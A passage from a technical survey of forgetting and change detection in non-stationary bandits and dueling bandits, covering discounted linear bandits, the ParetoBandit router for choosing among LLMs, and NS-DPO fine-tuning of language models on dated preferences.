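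estimate − θ_t = V⁻¹ Σ w_s a_s a_sᵀ(θ_s − θ_t) + V⁻¹( Σ w_s η_s a_s − λθ_t ).

The first part, the *tracking error*, measures how far the old weights pull the estimate from the current ones, and is zero if θ has never changed. The second part is the *noise*, together with a small pull towards zero from λ. With one constant feature, the two parts are the lag and the noise of an ordinary forgetting average.

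Wang, Zhao and Zhou (2026), in *Revisiting Weighted Strategy for Non-stationary Parametric Bandits and MDPs*, simplified the analysis of both errors. Earlier proofs measured them on different scales, so D-LinUCB had to maintain a second matrix with squared weights. They instead split each weight into two square roots and apply one to the noise and the other to the features. A standard inequality for unweighted data then bounds the noise, and the algorithm needs only one matrix.

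Let P be the total distance that θ moves in T rounds and L the memory length. Apart from constants and logarithms, their bound on the regret is

L^(3/2)·P + d·T/√L.

The first term comes from tracking and the second from noise. They balance at L = √(dT/P), which gives a regret of order d^(3/4)·P^(1/4)·T^(3/4).

Russac and colleagues stated a better rate for D-LinUCB, proportional to T^(2/3), but later work found a gap in the proof. Wang and colleagues recount that the repaired proof gives T^(3/4). Their own analysis leaves this exponent unchanged and lowers the exponent of d from 7/8 to 3/4. That improvement comes only from taking d into account when choosing ρ, which would also help the older algorithm.

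The correction also changes the recommended memory length. For the gradual turn in the 2019 simulation, the original formula gives about 390 rounds and the 2026 formula gives about 87. Both formulas minimise upper bounds, so neither necessarily gives the best setting in practice.

### Yes-or-no feedback

A linear formula can predict a click probability above 1 or below 0. *Algorithms for Non-Stationary Generalized Linear Bandits* (Russac, Cappé and Garivier, 2020) replaces it with a curve such as the logistic function, which the Bradley–Terry model also uses. The paper's discounted algorithm, *D-GLUCB*, chooses the feature weights that make the observed clicks most probable, again giving older clicks less influence. It still learns from one option at a time rather than from comparisons between two, as dueling bandits do.

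The least-squares learner can summarise its whole past in V and b. The logistic equation has no such summary, so solving it exactly requires the learner to keep the old observations and go through them again. This version therefore loses one advantage of forgetting.

The flat ends of the logistic curve, which make Elo ratings adapt slowly to uneven pairs, also make the regret bounds larger. The bounds include the factor 1/c, where c is the smallest slope of the curve. At a click rate of 99.3%, 1/c is about 150.

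Russac, Cappé and Garivier proved a rate of T^(2/3) for abrupt changes but left the case of gradual drift open. Wang and colleagues improved the best rate for a forgetting learner under gradual drift from T^(4/5) to T^(3/4).

| Setting | Exponent of T before | Exponent of T after | Other improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, drift | 3/4 | 3/4 | exponent of d falls from 7/8 to 3/4 |
| Generalized linear, drift | 4/5 | 3/4 | 1/c becomes 1/c^(3/4) |
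| Logistic, drift | 4/5 | 3/4 | 1/c becomes 1/√c |
| Logistic, abrupt changes | 2/3 | 2/3 | leading term no longer contains c |

For a million rounds, leaving out all other factors, T^(4/5) is about 63,000 and T^(3/4) is about 32,000. The known lower limit for linear bandits under drift grows as T^(2/3), which is 10,000. An algorithm called MASTER reaches that rate by detecting changes and restarting, without being told the amount of drift beforehand. But it requires a fixed set of options, while the forgetting learners also work when the options vary from round to round. No one yet knows whether a learner with an adaptive forgetting factor could reach the same rate.

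### A router for language models

Companies that use several language models can save money by sending easy prompts to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive model. Taberner-Miller (2026), in *ParetoBandit*, built a router that learns these assignments with a discounted linear bandit. It chooses among three models:

| Model | Average cost per request | Average quality score |
|---|---|---|
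| Llama-3.1-8B | $0.000029 | 0.793 |
| Mistral-Large | $0.00053 | 0.923 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | $0.015 | 0.932 |

The router turns each prompt into 26 features and keeps a separate least-squares estimate for each model. It sends the prompt to the model with the highest value of

predicted quality + α·uncertainty − (λ_c + λ_t)·cost,

where cost is on a logarithmic scale from 0 to 1. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, scores each answer from 0 to 1 for reasoning, instruction following and clarity. The router sees the score of the chosen model only.

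The router's forgetting factor is 0.997, so its memory length is 333 requests and a score loses half its weight after 231. Scores lose weight with every request, including those sent to other models. As in discounted UCB, a model's estimated quality does not change while the router is not using it, but the uncertainty term grows, up to a limit of about 14 times its normal size.

The operator also sets a maximum average cost per request. A *budget pacer* tracks recent spending using its own forgetting average with a factor of 0.95, which corresponds to a memory of 20 requests. When recent spending is above the limit, λ_t rises and makes the router less likely to choose expensive models. Whenever λ_t is above zero, the router also excludes the most expensive model.

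### A model gets worse and then recovers

To test the router, Taberner-Miller used 1,824 prompts from nine public benchmarks and scores collected in advance. For the first 608 prompts, all the models performed normally. For the next 608, the simulation lowered Mistral's score to 0.75, about 18% below normal, without changing its price. It then restored the original scores and repeated the first 608 prompts. The results are averages over 20 runs with different random seeds.

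In this test, a model's quality changes while the judge's standards stay the same. A change in what users like would also make old scores misleading, but it could affect the scores of all three models at once.

With a moderate budget of $0.00066 per request, Mistral's share of the prompts fell from 71% to 50% while its answers were worse. After the repair, its share rose only to 54%. The average score still recovered to 0.863, or 97.5% of its original 0.885.

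The second result looks much better than the first because Llama's average score is only 0.13 below Mistral's. Sending 17% of the prompts to Llama instead of Mistral lowers the overall average by about 0.022, which matches the observed loss. The router had recovered most of its quality, but Mistral had regained only about a fifth of its lost share of prompts.

Because of the budget, nearly all the prompts that the router took away from Mistral had to go to Llama. One request to Gemini costs about 23 times the average allowance, so Gemini can answer only about 2% of prompts. Without a budget, the router gave Gemini about 17 percentage points more of the prompts. The average score then stayed at about 0.93 during the failure, but costs rose by 24%.

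### Why the return was slow

Part of the delay comes from the forgetting factor. After 608 prompts, observations from before the repair still have 16% of their original weight. The 54% also appears to be an average over the whole final stage, so it would include the early prompts, when most of the evidence about Mistral was still out of date.

The cost penalty makes even a small remaining error matter. At ParetoBandit's default settings, the fixed penalty λ_c lowers Mistral's total by 0.10 relative to Llama's. Mistral's average quality advantage is 0.13, so it leads by only 0.03 on an average prompt. Immediately after the repair, the router underestimates Mistral by about 0.145. If Mistral keeps receiving a steady share of prompts, forgetting takes about 520 requests, most of the final stage, to reduce this error to 0.03. Mistral regains prompts sooner where its advantage is larger. When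 the pacer raises λ_t, Mistral takes longer to regain the others.

The uncertainty bonus is too small to help much. With α = 0.01 and half of the prompts going to Mistral, the bonus is typically about 0.004, compared with a cost penalty of at least 0.10. Taberner-Miller attributes part of the recovery to the extra bonus for models that haven't been used recently. But at a 50% share, Mistral rarely went unused for more than a few requests, so this extra bonus can have contributed little unless some runs had almost stopped using Mistral.

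When an operator adds a new model, ParetoBandit avoids this problem by sending the model 20 prompts regardless of its predicted quality. In one test, the router then adopted a good, cheap new model in all 80 runs, within about 142 requests. Forced trials could also reveal that an old model has improved. But the router gets no signal when a model is repaired, so it would have to repeat the trials regularly, and the operator would pay for them even when nothing had changed.

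A price change is easier to handle, because the router doesn't have to try a model to learn its price. When the simulation made Gemini almost free, the average score on the tightest budget rose by 0.071. After the old price returned, spending went back to within 4% of the limit.

That experiment also showed that forgetting can lead to overspending. On the tightest budget, a version with forgetting but no pacer spent 2.62 times the limit before the price cut and 5.5 times after the price went back up. A version with neither spent 1.07 and 1.09 times the limit in the same periods. Forgetting keeps the router uncertain about models it seldom uses, and the uncertainty bonus then pushes it toward the expensive ones.

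### How large a failure the router can recover from

In an appendix, Taberner-Miller varied Mistral's score during the failure from 0.85 down to 0.05, again with the moderate budget. Recovery counted as full if the average score in the final stage was at least 97% of the original. The appendix measures the size of a failure against the router's normal average of 0.89, so a score of 0.75 counts as a 16% failure, not 18%.

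| Prompts after the repair | Largest failure with full recovery | Recovery after the worst failures |
|---|---|---|
| 608 | about 17% | about 90% |
| 1,216 | about 30% | about 93% |

The main test was therefore just inside the limit for 608 prompts. After larger failures, the average score was still rising when the experiment ended. This suggests that the router needs more time, but doesn't prove that it would eventually recover completely. After some failures of 10% or less, the final score was slightly above the original because the router had found better assignments for some prompts.

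Doubling the initial error adds only one half-life, or 231 requests, to the recovery time, as long as the model keeps receiving prompts. If the router stops using the model altogether, the estimate for that model stays low until the router tries it again.

All these tests replay stored scores, so the judge always gives the same answer the same score. Taberner-Miller notes that noisy human feedback remains untested. That noise could matter a lot at this memory length. Suppose users gave Mistral a thumbs-up 92% of the time and it answered half of the prompts. With 26 features, the predicted approval rate for a typical prompt would have a standard error of about 0.08, more than half of the average difference between Mistral and Llama.

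### Why ordinary tuning selects no forgetting

Developers usually tune a learner by choosing the settings that perform best on past data. Taberner-Miller points out that tuning for a single objective typically leads to no forgetting. If the data doesn't change, forgetting only reduces the effective sample size. Tuning ParetoBandit only for performance under stable conditions gave ρ = 1, which means no forgetting.

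The final search added a second objective, the average score after Mistral's quality suddenly drops to 0.50. It then looked for the point beyond which improving one objective further would disproportionately worsen the other. This gave ρ = 0.997, which lowered performance under stable conditions by only about 0.08%.

The search also fixed how soon new evidence should outweigh the data from which the router starts. If those data count as n₀ observations, the two have equal weight after

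m = ln(1 + n₀(1−ρ)) / ln(1/ρ)

requests. When n₀ equals the memory length, this is the familiar half-life. Taberner-Miller set m to 500, which at ρ = 0.997 gives the initial data the weight of 1,164 observations. Repeating the search with m set to 250 and 1,000 gave ρ = 0.996 and 0.994, with almost the same performance.

This procedure tunes the router to handle a failure, but the developer still chooses how severe the failure is and how long it lasts. In the tuning data, Mistral failed halfway through 1,785 prompts. If real failures are much rarer, the router should have a longer memory under Garivier and Moulines's square-root rule.

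## Dueling bandits: forgetting, detecting and the limits of both

ParetoBandit's judge gives every answer a score, but people often find it easier to say which of two answers they prefer. In a *dueling bandit* problem, the learner picks two of K options in each round and sees only which one wins. A *preference matrix* gives the probability that each option beats each of the others, and it may change over time.

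An option's regret is the best option's probability of beating it, minus 0.5, so an option that loses to the best one 60% of the time has a regret of 0.1. The regret for a round is the average over the two options the learner picks. It is zero only if the learner picks the best option twice, and comparing an option with itself gives no information. Discounted UCB keeps measuring the option it relies on, but a dueling learner that has settled on one option can detect a change only by continuing to compare it with others, which adds regret.

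### Condorcet and Borda winners

The "best" option can mean two things. The *Condorcet winner* beats each other option with a probability above 50%. The *Borda winner* has the highest *Borda score*, which is the probability that an option beats another one chosen at random. A Borda winner always exists, but there may be no Condorcet winner if preferences form a cycle. uBorda sorts options by average rank, which for full rankings gives the same order as sorting by Borda score.

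Suppose A beats each of B and C 55% of the time. At first B always beats C, but later C always beats B.

| Option | Borda score before | Borda score after |
|---|---|---|
| A | 55% | 55% |
| B | 72.5% | 22.5% |
| C | 22.5% | 72.5% |

A is the Condorcet winner throughout, but the Borda winner changes from B to C, which used to come last. A learner looking for the Borda winner therefore has to change its recommendation, while one looking for the Condorcet winner does not.

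### How to measure change

Kleine Buening and Saha (2022) used this example in *ANACONDA* to compare measures of change. They had B and C swap places in each of T rounds.

| Measure | What it counts | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Switches, S | Changes of the preference matrix | T − 1 |
| Total variation, V | The largest change in any win probability, summed over rounds | T − 1 |
| Winner switches | Changes of the Condorcet winner | 0 |
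| Significant shifts | Times at which no option has remained safe | 0 |

An option stops being safe when its regret over some stretch of n rounds reaches √(Kn). A *significant shift* occurs once every option has stopped being safe since the previous significant shift. With ten options (K = 10), an option that loses to the best one by 60–40 stops being safe after 1,000 rounds. If preferences reverse for a shorter time and then return, the old favourite stays safe and the reversal does not count as a significant shift.

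### Regret rates for switches and drift

Saha and Gupta (2021), in *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, proved that a learner can keep its regret to about

√(SKT) for switches, or V^(1/3)·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3) for total variation,

leaving out constants and logarithms. For ten options, a million rounds and S = 10, the first expression is 10,000. With V = 10, the second is about 46,000. The largest possible regret is 500,000.

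Both rates follow from a comparison with a learner that restarts. If preferences never change, the best achievable worst-case regret grows as √(KT). A learner that knew when the changes happened could restart at each one and incur regret of √(KT/S) in each of S equal segments, for a total of √(SKT). For gradual drift, it could restart every D rounds. Outdated preferences would then add at most about DV to the total regret, and relearning would add about T√(K/D). The two terms balance at D = (T√K/V)^(2/3), or about 4,600 rounds in the example. D has the same role as the memory length of a forgetting average.

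Saha and Gupta also proved that no algorithm can improve on either rate by more than logarithmic factors. Detecting changes therefore cannot give a better worst-case growth rate. It can only help by lowering the constants, doing better in easier cases, or removing the need to know S or V in advance.

Their algorithm, *DEX3.S*, doesn't detect changes. It runs two copies of a standard bandit algorithm against each other, and each copy keeps a weight for every option. A round has four steps:

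1. Each copy draws an option, mostly in proportion to the weights but with a small minimum probability for every option.
2. The copy whose option wins gets a reward of 1, and the other gets 0. Each divides its reward by the probability of drawing that option, to make up for options it rarely draws. Rarely drawn options also get a small bonus.
3. Each copy multiplies the option's weight by exp(η × estimated reward), where η is the step size.
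4. Each copy adds a small fraction of its total weight, e/T, to the weight of every option.

Step 4 keeps old evidence from dominating by preventing any option's share of the weight from falling much below 1/T, however long that option has been losing. Without this step, an old favourite could build up a lead that takes as long to overturn as it took to build, as with a plain average.

The algorithm requires T and either S or V in advance, because they determine the step η. If S is unknown, the guarantee weakens to S√(KT), which in the example is about 32,000 instead of 10,000. Even with the right S, the recommended step is only 0.001. If one option wins ten percentage points more often than another against the same opponents, its relative weight takes about 10,000 rounds to grow by a factor of e, ignoring the bonus. The step is this small because the guarantee must also hold when preferences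 are nearly even.

In simulations with ten options, DEX3.S did slightly better over long runs than the version without step 4. The changes in that test were small, typically about five percentage points per pair, so an outdated favourite was often still a reasonable choice.

### Detecting a change and restarting

Kolpaczki, Bengs and Hüllermeier (2022), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, call methods that devalue old data *passive* and methods that look for changes *active*. Their active method, Monitored Dueling Bandits, adds a test for changes to any dueling algorithm designed for fixed preferences. In a fixed share of rounds, it works through all K(K−1)/2 pairs in turn. For each pair, it keeps the last w of these results and compares the number of wins in the older half with the number in the newer half. If they differ by more than a threshold b, it discards all its data and restarts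 the algorithm.

If preferences do not change, the chance of a false alarm in T rounds is at most 2T·exp(−2b²/w). A higher threshold b makes false alarms rarer but requires a longer window w to detect the same change, and a longer window takes more rounds to fill.

Suppose a learner has five options and a million rounds, divided into ten equal segments. In the experiments of Kolpaczki and colleagues, at least one win probability moved by 60 percentage points at every change. For changes of this size, their formulas give a window of 424 results and a threshold of about 63 wins. With these settings, the probability of a false alarm in a million unchanged rounds is at most about 1%. The learner spends 9% of all rounds on monitoring, comparing each pair once every 108 rounds. Collecting half a window of new results for every pair therefore takes about 23,000 rounds, which is the guaranteed limit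 on the delay in detecting a change.

Smaller changes make this much worse. If a 60–40 preference reverses, the win probability changes by only 20 percentage points, and the window grows to about 3,800 results. Monitoring then uses 28% of rounds, and the delay can reach 68,000 rounds. The guarantee also requires preferences to stay constant for at least 274,000 rounds at a time, but each segment in the example has only 100,000.

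Watching every pair also leads to unnecessary restarts. When B and C swap places in the three-option example, the alarm goes off and the learner discards its correct estimate that A is the Condorcet winner.

Another of their methods, *DETECT*, avoids this by monitoring only the suspected winner's duels, which needs K−1 windows. In principle, this can catch any change of winner, because a new Condorcet winner must start beating the old one. DETECT is designed for *weak regret*, which is zero if at least one of the two chosen options is the best. That suits a site that shows two products and lets the visitor buy the better one. Monitoring adds no weak regret while the suspected winner is the true one, but if the suspected winner is wrong, DETECT may monitor the wrong pairs for a long time.

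*Beat the Winner Reset*, also for weak regret, needs no detection window. The current favourite plays one challenger until either reaches a target number of wins. The target rises with each match the favourite wins and returns to its starting value when the favourite loses. If the best option beats its closest rival 60% of the time, the target starts at 67 wins and reaches about 280 after a hundred straight match wins. The algorithm discards the score of every finished match and keeps only the length of the favourite's winning streak. Kolpaczki and colleagues stress that it does not require T or the number of changes. But the formula for the target includes the smallest gap between the winner and any other option, which users rarely know.

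In their simulations, Monitored Dueling Bandits had lower regret than both DEX3.S and the same dueling algorithm without an alarm. The test favoured detection because the changes were large and the learner was given their size and number. It did not include a learner with geometric forgetting.

### When a missed change hides the next one

A detector that misses one change becomes worse at detecting later ones. Suppose voters prefer A by 60–40 for 1,000 votes and then B by 60–40 for 1,000 votes, and the detector misses the reversal. If opinion then becomes evenly divided, the new votes have the same average as the 2,000 old ones, so a detector that compares recent votes with the average since its last restart has no difference to detect.

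Gafni, Iyengar and Zeevi (2026), in *The Cost of Learning Under Multiple Change Points*, call this *endogenous confounding*. They studied a learner that tracks a changing average, such as the mean vote between two options. Their algorithm, *ATC*, averages all data since its last restart. At every step it tries each possible split of those data and restarts if the averages before and after any split differ by more than a threshold, which is higher when one side has few observations. ATC deliberately ignores changes too small or too brief to matter. Gafni and colleagues proved that these missed changes weaken the evidence for later ones only by an amount that grows logarithmically with the time since the restart.

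ATC requires the noise level of the data as an input, but not the number of changes or the length of the stream. Its total squared error after S changes is at most of order (S+1)·log T, and no method can do better than (S+1)·log(T/(S+1)).

The table applies ATC's alarm rule to votes between two options, with 10,000 votes before the reversal and false alarms limited to 5%. ATC raises the alarm roughly when the expected difference reaches the threshold. It then discards all the votes, including those cast since the reversal, and needs more to establish the ranking. The last column gives the recovery time for geometric forgetting with the best ρ for a 60–40 reversal. Both recovery times come from Hoeffding's inequality with a 5% failure probability.

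| Reversal | Votes until alarm | Recovery with ATC | Recovery with forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60–40 | 420 | 570 | 268 |
| 90–10 | 25 | 35 | 100 |

After a 60–40 reversal, a restart must come within 118 votes to beat the best forgetting factor, and ATC takes far longer than that. But ATC adapts to the size of the change, so it recovers from a large one about three times as fast as an average tuned for small ones. Forgetting is therefore better when the changes that matter are modest and the user can set a smallest gap, while detection is better for large, rare changes.

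A test on real data fits this. Gafni and colleagues tracked processor use in a cluster of Amazon servers and compared ATC with a sliding window and a discounted mean, both tuned beforehand. ATC had the lowest total error, and its advantage was clearest after a large jump near the end.

### Finding changes in a stored record

Someone who has kept all the comparisons can look for changes afterwards, using data from before and after each change. Li and colleagues do this for Bradley–Terry scores. Their method divides the record into segments, fits separate scores to each segment and adds a fixed penalty per segment, so an extra cut has to improve the fit by more than the penalty. Dynamic programming finds the best set of cuts without trying every combination. A final step moves each cut to the best position between its neighbours.

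The guaranteed limit on the error in locating a change grows with the square of the number of items and shrinks with the square of the jump in the scores. In a simulation with ten items and changes every 500 comparisons, the method found the right number of changes in all 100 runs, and the largest location error in each run averaged nine comparisons. With 100 items and changes every 2,000 comparisons, it averaged 12. These changes reversed or swapped large parts of the order, so smaller changes would be harder to locate.

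Li and colleagues also applied the method to 36 seasons of US professional basketball and found seven changes. The Chicago Bulls ranked first of 24 teams in the segment ending in 1998, the year Michael Jordan retired, and last in the next one. Their estimated chance of beating an average team fell from 72% to 24%.

A site that stores its votes, as Arena does, could use this kind of search to date an unannounced change to a model. A learner that stores only forgetting averages no longer has the data to do this.

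Brief changes take many measurements to find, even when the learner can choose where to measure. *The Sample Complexity of Multiple Change Point Identification under Bandit Feedback* (Graf and Thuot, 2026) studies a function that jumps at unknown points, such as a material's properties at different temperatures. The function stays fixed, and the learner can measure it at any point, any number of times. The number of measurements needed to detect a jump of size Δ is roughly proportional to 1/(sΔ²), where s is the distance to the nearest other jump. Finding two jumps that are 1% of the range apart therefore takes about 100 times as many measurements as their size alone would suggest.

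### Adapting without knowing the number of changes

DEX3.S and Monitored Dueling Bandits both have to be tuned in advance to how often preferences will change. Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm, *ANACONDA*, does not. Apart from logarithmic factors, its regret is at most K√(ST), where S now counts only changes of the Condorcet winner. This bound requires a Condorcet winner in every round, but the other options may form cycles.

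ANACONDA compares random pairs from a set of options that still look good. It removes an option when another has clearly outperformed it over some past interval, and restarts when no good options are left. Because a removed option may later become the best, ANACONDA schedules *replays* at random times, during which it considers every option again. Short replays are frequent and can reveal large changes quickly, while long replays are rare but can reveal small changes. After 10,000 rounds without a restart, each round has a 1 in 400 chance of starting a 16-round replay and a 1 in 3,200 chance of starting a 1,024-round replay.

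When B and C exchange places in every round, Saha and Gupta's bound exceeds the number of rounds and so guarantees nothing. Ignoring logarithmic factors, ANACONDA's bound grows only as K√T, as if preferences had never changed. But the full bound includes a factor of log³T, which is about 2,600 for a million rounds, enough to push the bound above the largest possible regret. The result shows that adaptation is possible on long enough streams, but not that ANACONDA would do better than a well-tuned forgetting learner on a stream of realistic length.

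### When a learner can ignore insignificant changes

Counting winner switches can still exaggerate the difficulty, for instance when two nearly equal options keep exchanging first place. Ideally, regret would depend only on significant shifts. Kleine Buening and Saha proved this for ANACONDA under two further conditions on any three options where A ranks above B and B above C:

- *Strong stochastic transitivity*: A beats C by at least as much as A beats B, and by at least as much as B beats C.
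- *Stochastic triangle inequality*: A's margin over C is at most the sum of the other two margins.

The Bradley–Terry model satisfies both conditions. They let a learner judge an option by its duels with a stand-in, without having to compare it directly with a winner that keeps changing.

*When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?* (Suk and Agarwal, 2023) improved the rate under these conditions from K√(ST) to √(KST), where S is the number of significant shifts. With K = 100 options, the new rate is ten times smaller. The algorithm includes a current candidate in every duel, so it avoids spreading comparisons over all pairs.

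They also proved that both conditions are necessary. Suppose a coin toss selects one of two preference matrices in each round. In one, A always beats C, while A beats B and B beats C by tiny margins. The other reverses every result. B is always almost as good as the winner, so no significant shift ever occurs. A and C each have a regret of one half in about half the rounds.

The learner cannot discover that B is the safe choice, because A beats C in half the rounds and loses in the other half, and every other pair also looks evenly matched. Always choosing B doesn't work either, because A and B could exchange roles in both matrices. A would then be the safe choice, and the learner would see the same coin tosses. For any algorithm, at least one such case leads to a regret of T/8 or more, so the average loss per round never approaches zero. This does not contradict Saha and Gupta's rates, because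 the matrix changes in about half of all rounds, and with that many changes their bounds grow just as fast as this regret.

The two matrices satisfy strong transitivity but violate the triangle inequality, because one arm barely beats a second and the second barely beats a third, yet the first always beats the third. Suk and Agarwal give another construction that violates only transitivity.

This impossibility result measures regret against each round's matrix. If the coin toss instead decided which of two equally large groups the next voter came from, the population's preferences would not change. The three options would be tied, and a forgetting average would correctly estimate a tie. When preferences really do change this rapidly and a wrong choice at that moment matters, neither forgetting nor detection can solve the problem from the comparisons alone.

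### What a weighted Borda score recovers

Suk and Agarwal (2024), in *Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion*, looked for a middle ground using a *weighted Borda score*, which is an option's probability of beating an opponent drawn with chosen weights. Equal weights give the ordinary Borda score. If all the weight is on the Condorcet winner, an option's shortfall in score is exactly its Condorcet regret. The learner doesn't know which option is the winner, so the algorithm tracks K scores for every option, one for each possible winner.

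For the ordinary Borda winner, the algorithm's regret grows as S^(1/3)·K^(1/3)·T^(2/3), where S counts significant changes. This is the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors, and the algorithm achieves it for any preference matrix without knowing S. But T^(2/3) is worse than the √T for Condorcet winners, because the learner has to keep including weak opponents to estimate how often each option beats a random one. With ten options, a million rounds and S = 1, the Borda rate is about 21,500, while the best Condorcet rate is about 3,200.

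For Condorcet winners, the new result replaces transitivity and the triangle inequality with a weaker condition. Some option must do at least as well against each opponent as every other option does. The remaining options may form cycles. The three-option example fails this condition because A beats C only 55% of the time, while B at first always beats C.

Under this condition, the regret grows as K^(2/3)·T^(2/3)·S^(1/3), where S is the number of periods in which some option stays approximately as good as the winner against every opponent. With ten options, a million rounds and one such period, this guarantee is better than ANACONDA's only if the exact winner changes more than about 21 times.

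These adaptive methods also require much more computation than forgetting. Suk and Agarwal's algorithm checks past intervals for signs of change, so its running time for Borda winners grows as KT². With ten options and a million rounds, that is on the order of ten trillion operations, compared with ten million for DEX3.S. Among forgetting learners, the discounted logistic bandits described earlier had to keep their old observations, but *Nonstationary Generalized Linear Bandits with Discounted Online Mirror Descent* (2026) introduces a version whose memory and computation per round stay constant. Its regret grows as T^(2/3) under abrupt changes and T^(3/4) under drift. It learns from one option at a time, so using it for duels would require further work.

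## NS-DPO: fine-tuning language models on dated preferences

A dueling learner picks its own comparisons and can repeat one to check for a change. Developers who fine-tune a language model often can't do this, because they collect a large set of comparisons before training, sometimes over many months. If preferences change during that time, the dataset mixes old judgments with new ones. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025) applied geometric forgetting to this case in *Right Now, Wrong Then*. Their method, *NS-DPO* (non-stationary direct preference optimization), adds one factor to a standard training loss.

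### Direct preference optimization

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit a reward model to people's comparisons of answers, using the Bradley–Terry formula with each answer's reward as its score. They then train the language model to give high-reward answers, while penalizing it for differing from a reference model. The penalty is a constant, τ, times a measure of how much the two models' answer probabilities differ.

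*Direct preference optimization* (DPO), which Rafael Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, skips the reward model. If r(x, a) is the reward for answer a to prompt x, the best language model under the penalty gives that answer a probability proportional to π_ref(a|x)·exp(r(x, a)/τ), where π_ref is the reference model. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, a) = τ·ln( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ) + a term that depends only on the prompt.

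Every language model π therefore implies a reward for every answer. The last term cancels when two answers to the same prompt are compared. If a person preferred a to a′, the implied lead of a is

h = τ·ln( π(a|x) / π_ref(a|x) ) − τ·ln( π(a′|x) / π_ref(a′|x) ).

The implied chance that a person prefers a is σ(h) = 1/(1 + exp(−h)), and DPO minimises the sum of −ln σ(h) over all comparisons. With τ = 0.1, the value that Son and colleagues used for language models, fitting a 60–40 preference means raising the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the other's to about 58 times its value under the reference model. For an answer of several hundred words, this takes only a small change in the probability of each word.

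### Discounting old comparisons

NS-DPO multiplies each comparison's loss by ρ raised to its age. If the model has to match preferences at step T and comparison i dates from step t_i, the loss is

Σ ρ^(T − t_i − 1) · (−ln σ(h_i)).

Comparisons from the newest step, T−1, keep their full weight, and ρ = 1 gives ordinary DPO. The gradient of the loss for one comparison is

−τ · ρ^(T − t − 1) · σ(−h) · ( ∇ln π(a|x) − ∇ln π(a′|x) ).

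Training steps against this gradient make the preferred answer more probable and the rejected one less probable. The factor σ(−h) is the probability the model currently gives to the wrong answer, so mistakes have more influence than comparisons the model already gets right. The new factor reduces that influence with age. At ρ = 0.95, a comparison 50 steps old has a weight of 0.077. If the model gets it wrong with h = −1, its total factor is 0.056, about half the 0.12 for a fresh comparison that the model already gets right with h = 2.

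If a dataset contained many votes on the same two answers, and the model could give them any probabilities, the loss would be smallest when σ(h) equals the weighted share of votes for a, with the same weights as in a forgetting average. At ρ = 0.95, the new votes therefore outweigh the old ones 14 steps after a reversal. More comparisons per step reduce the noise but don't change this delay.

Unlike Elo, NS-DPO can go through its data repeatedly and in any order, because each comparison has a date. The developer therefore has to keep both the comparisons and their dates. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) describes preference datasets as typically containing prompts, candidate answers and a label for the preferred answer. NS-DPO cannot discount older comparisons in a dataset without dates.

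### What the theorem assumes and guarantees

Son and colleagues analysed a simplified model under these assumptions:

- The probability of an answer is proportional to exp(φ(x, a)·θ), where φ(x, a) is a fixed list of d features and θ is a list of weights. Training changes only θ. Such a *log-linear policy* resembles a language model in which training adjusts only the last layer.
- The best θ can change at every step, but the distances it moves over T steps add up to at most B, which the developer knows.
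- Every step supplies at least a minimum and at most a maximum number of comparisons, so the size of the dataset, n, grows in proportion to T.
- The reference model's answers vary in every direction of the feature space.

They also limit the size of the features and weights, and require the best weights to sum to zero, as statisticians do with Bradley–Terry scores. Regret here is the expected reward that the trained model loses at step T compared with the best model for that step. As in the linear bandit, they separate the error from noise and the error from tracking. They set

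ρ = 1 − √(B/(dT)),

which gives a memory length of √(dT/B) steps, the same formula as in the latest analysis of linear bandits. The regret is then at most of order d·√B·n^(−1/4), apart from logarithms.

When preferences are fixed, the bound for standard methods shrinks as n^(−1/2). Halving the bound takes four times as much data at that rate and 16 times as much at NS-DPO's rate of n^(−1/4). Son and colleagues conclude that their rate matches that of methods for fixed preferences, but among the results they cite, it matches only the rate for a version of DPO designed for noisy labels. Their bound also approaches zero only if the total drift B grows more slowly than √n. If preferences keep drifting at a constant speed, B grows in proportion to n and the bound increases with more data.

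The theorem can't hold for every change that its assumptions allow. Suppose preferences stay fixed throughout the dataset and then change between the last comparison and step T. B is the same however long the dataset is, so for a large enough n the theorem's bound on regret is close to zero. But no comparison reflects the change, so no learner could adapt to it. The error is in the bound on tracking, where the proof replaces the weight of old data at the final step with a sum over many steps. In a bandit problem, regret adds up over all rounds, so a slow reaction to one change has little effect on the average, but a fine-tuned model has to be right at step T.

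The step in the proof does hold when the drift is spread evenly over the period. With abrupt shifts, it holds only if the last shift lies several memory lengths in the past. Under even drift, the recommended memory is also too short for very large datasets, because the noise part of the bound shrinks as n^(−1/4) while the tracking part shrinks faster, as n^(−1/2). Balancing the two would give a memory proportional to (T/B)^(2/3) and a regret of order n^(−1/3). The 2/3 power also suits Elo ratings under steady drift.

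### Gradual drift in simulated data

All the experiments measure *reward accuracy*, the share of test comparisons in which the trained model's implied reward is higher for the preferred answer (guessing gives 50%).

The first experiment uses a log-linear policy with eight features and 16 possible answers. It runs for 100 steps, with 20 comparisons at each step. The true weights stay fixed for 33 steps, rotate by 90 degrees over the next 33, and then stay fixed again. Son and colleagues compared DPO, NS-DPO and DPO with a sliding window, averaging over 10 runs. The two methods that forget old data did much better than DPO. NS-DPO stayed above 80% accuracy for every ρ from 0.5 to 0.97, which corresponds to memory lengths from 2 to 33 steps.

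This tolerance comes partly from the experiment's design. The last 34 steps all have the same preferences as the test, so any memory up to about that length gives most of its weight to current data. The theoretical formula gives ρ ≈ 0.94 here, well inside the range. The best window was 33 steps, which covered the stable period. Longer windows included conflicting data and did worse, while a 10-step window reached about the same accuracy as the best one, but more slowly.

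The second experiment simulates changing public opinion. Son and colleagues used survey questions on global issues, along with the share of people in each country who chose each answer. The labels follow American opinion for the first third of the 100 steps, shift gradually towards the opinion of Germany, Japan or Brazil, and then follow that country. They kept only answers whose shares differed by at least 20 percentage points between the United States and the other country, and tested the model on unseen questions. With ρ = 0.95, NS-DPO exceeded 60% accuracy for all three countries, while methods without forgetting reached about 55%. Adding the date to each prompt and training with ordinary DPO did not help noticeably.

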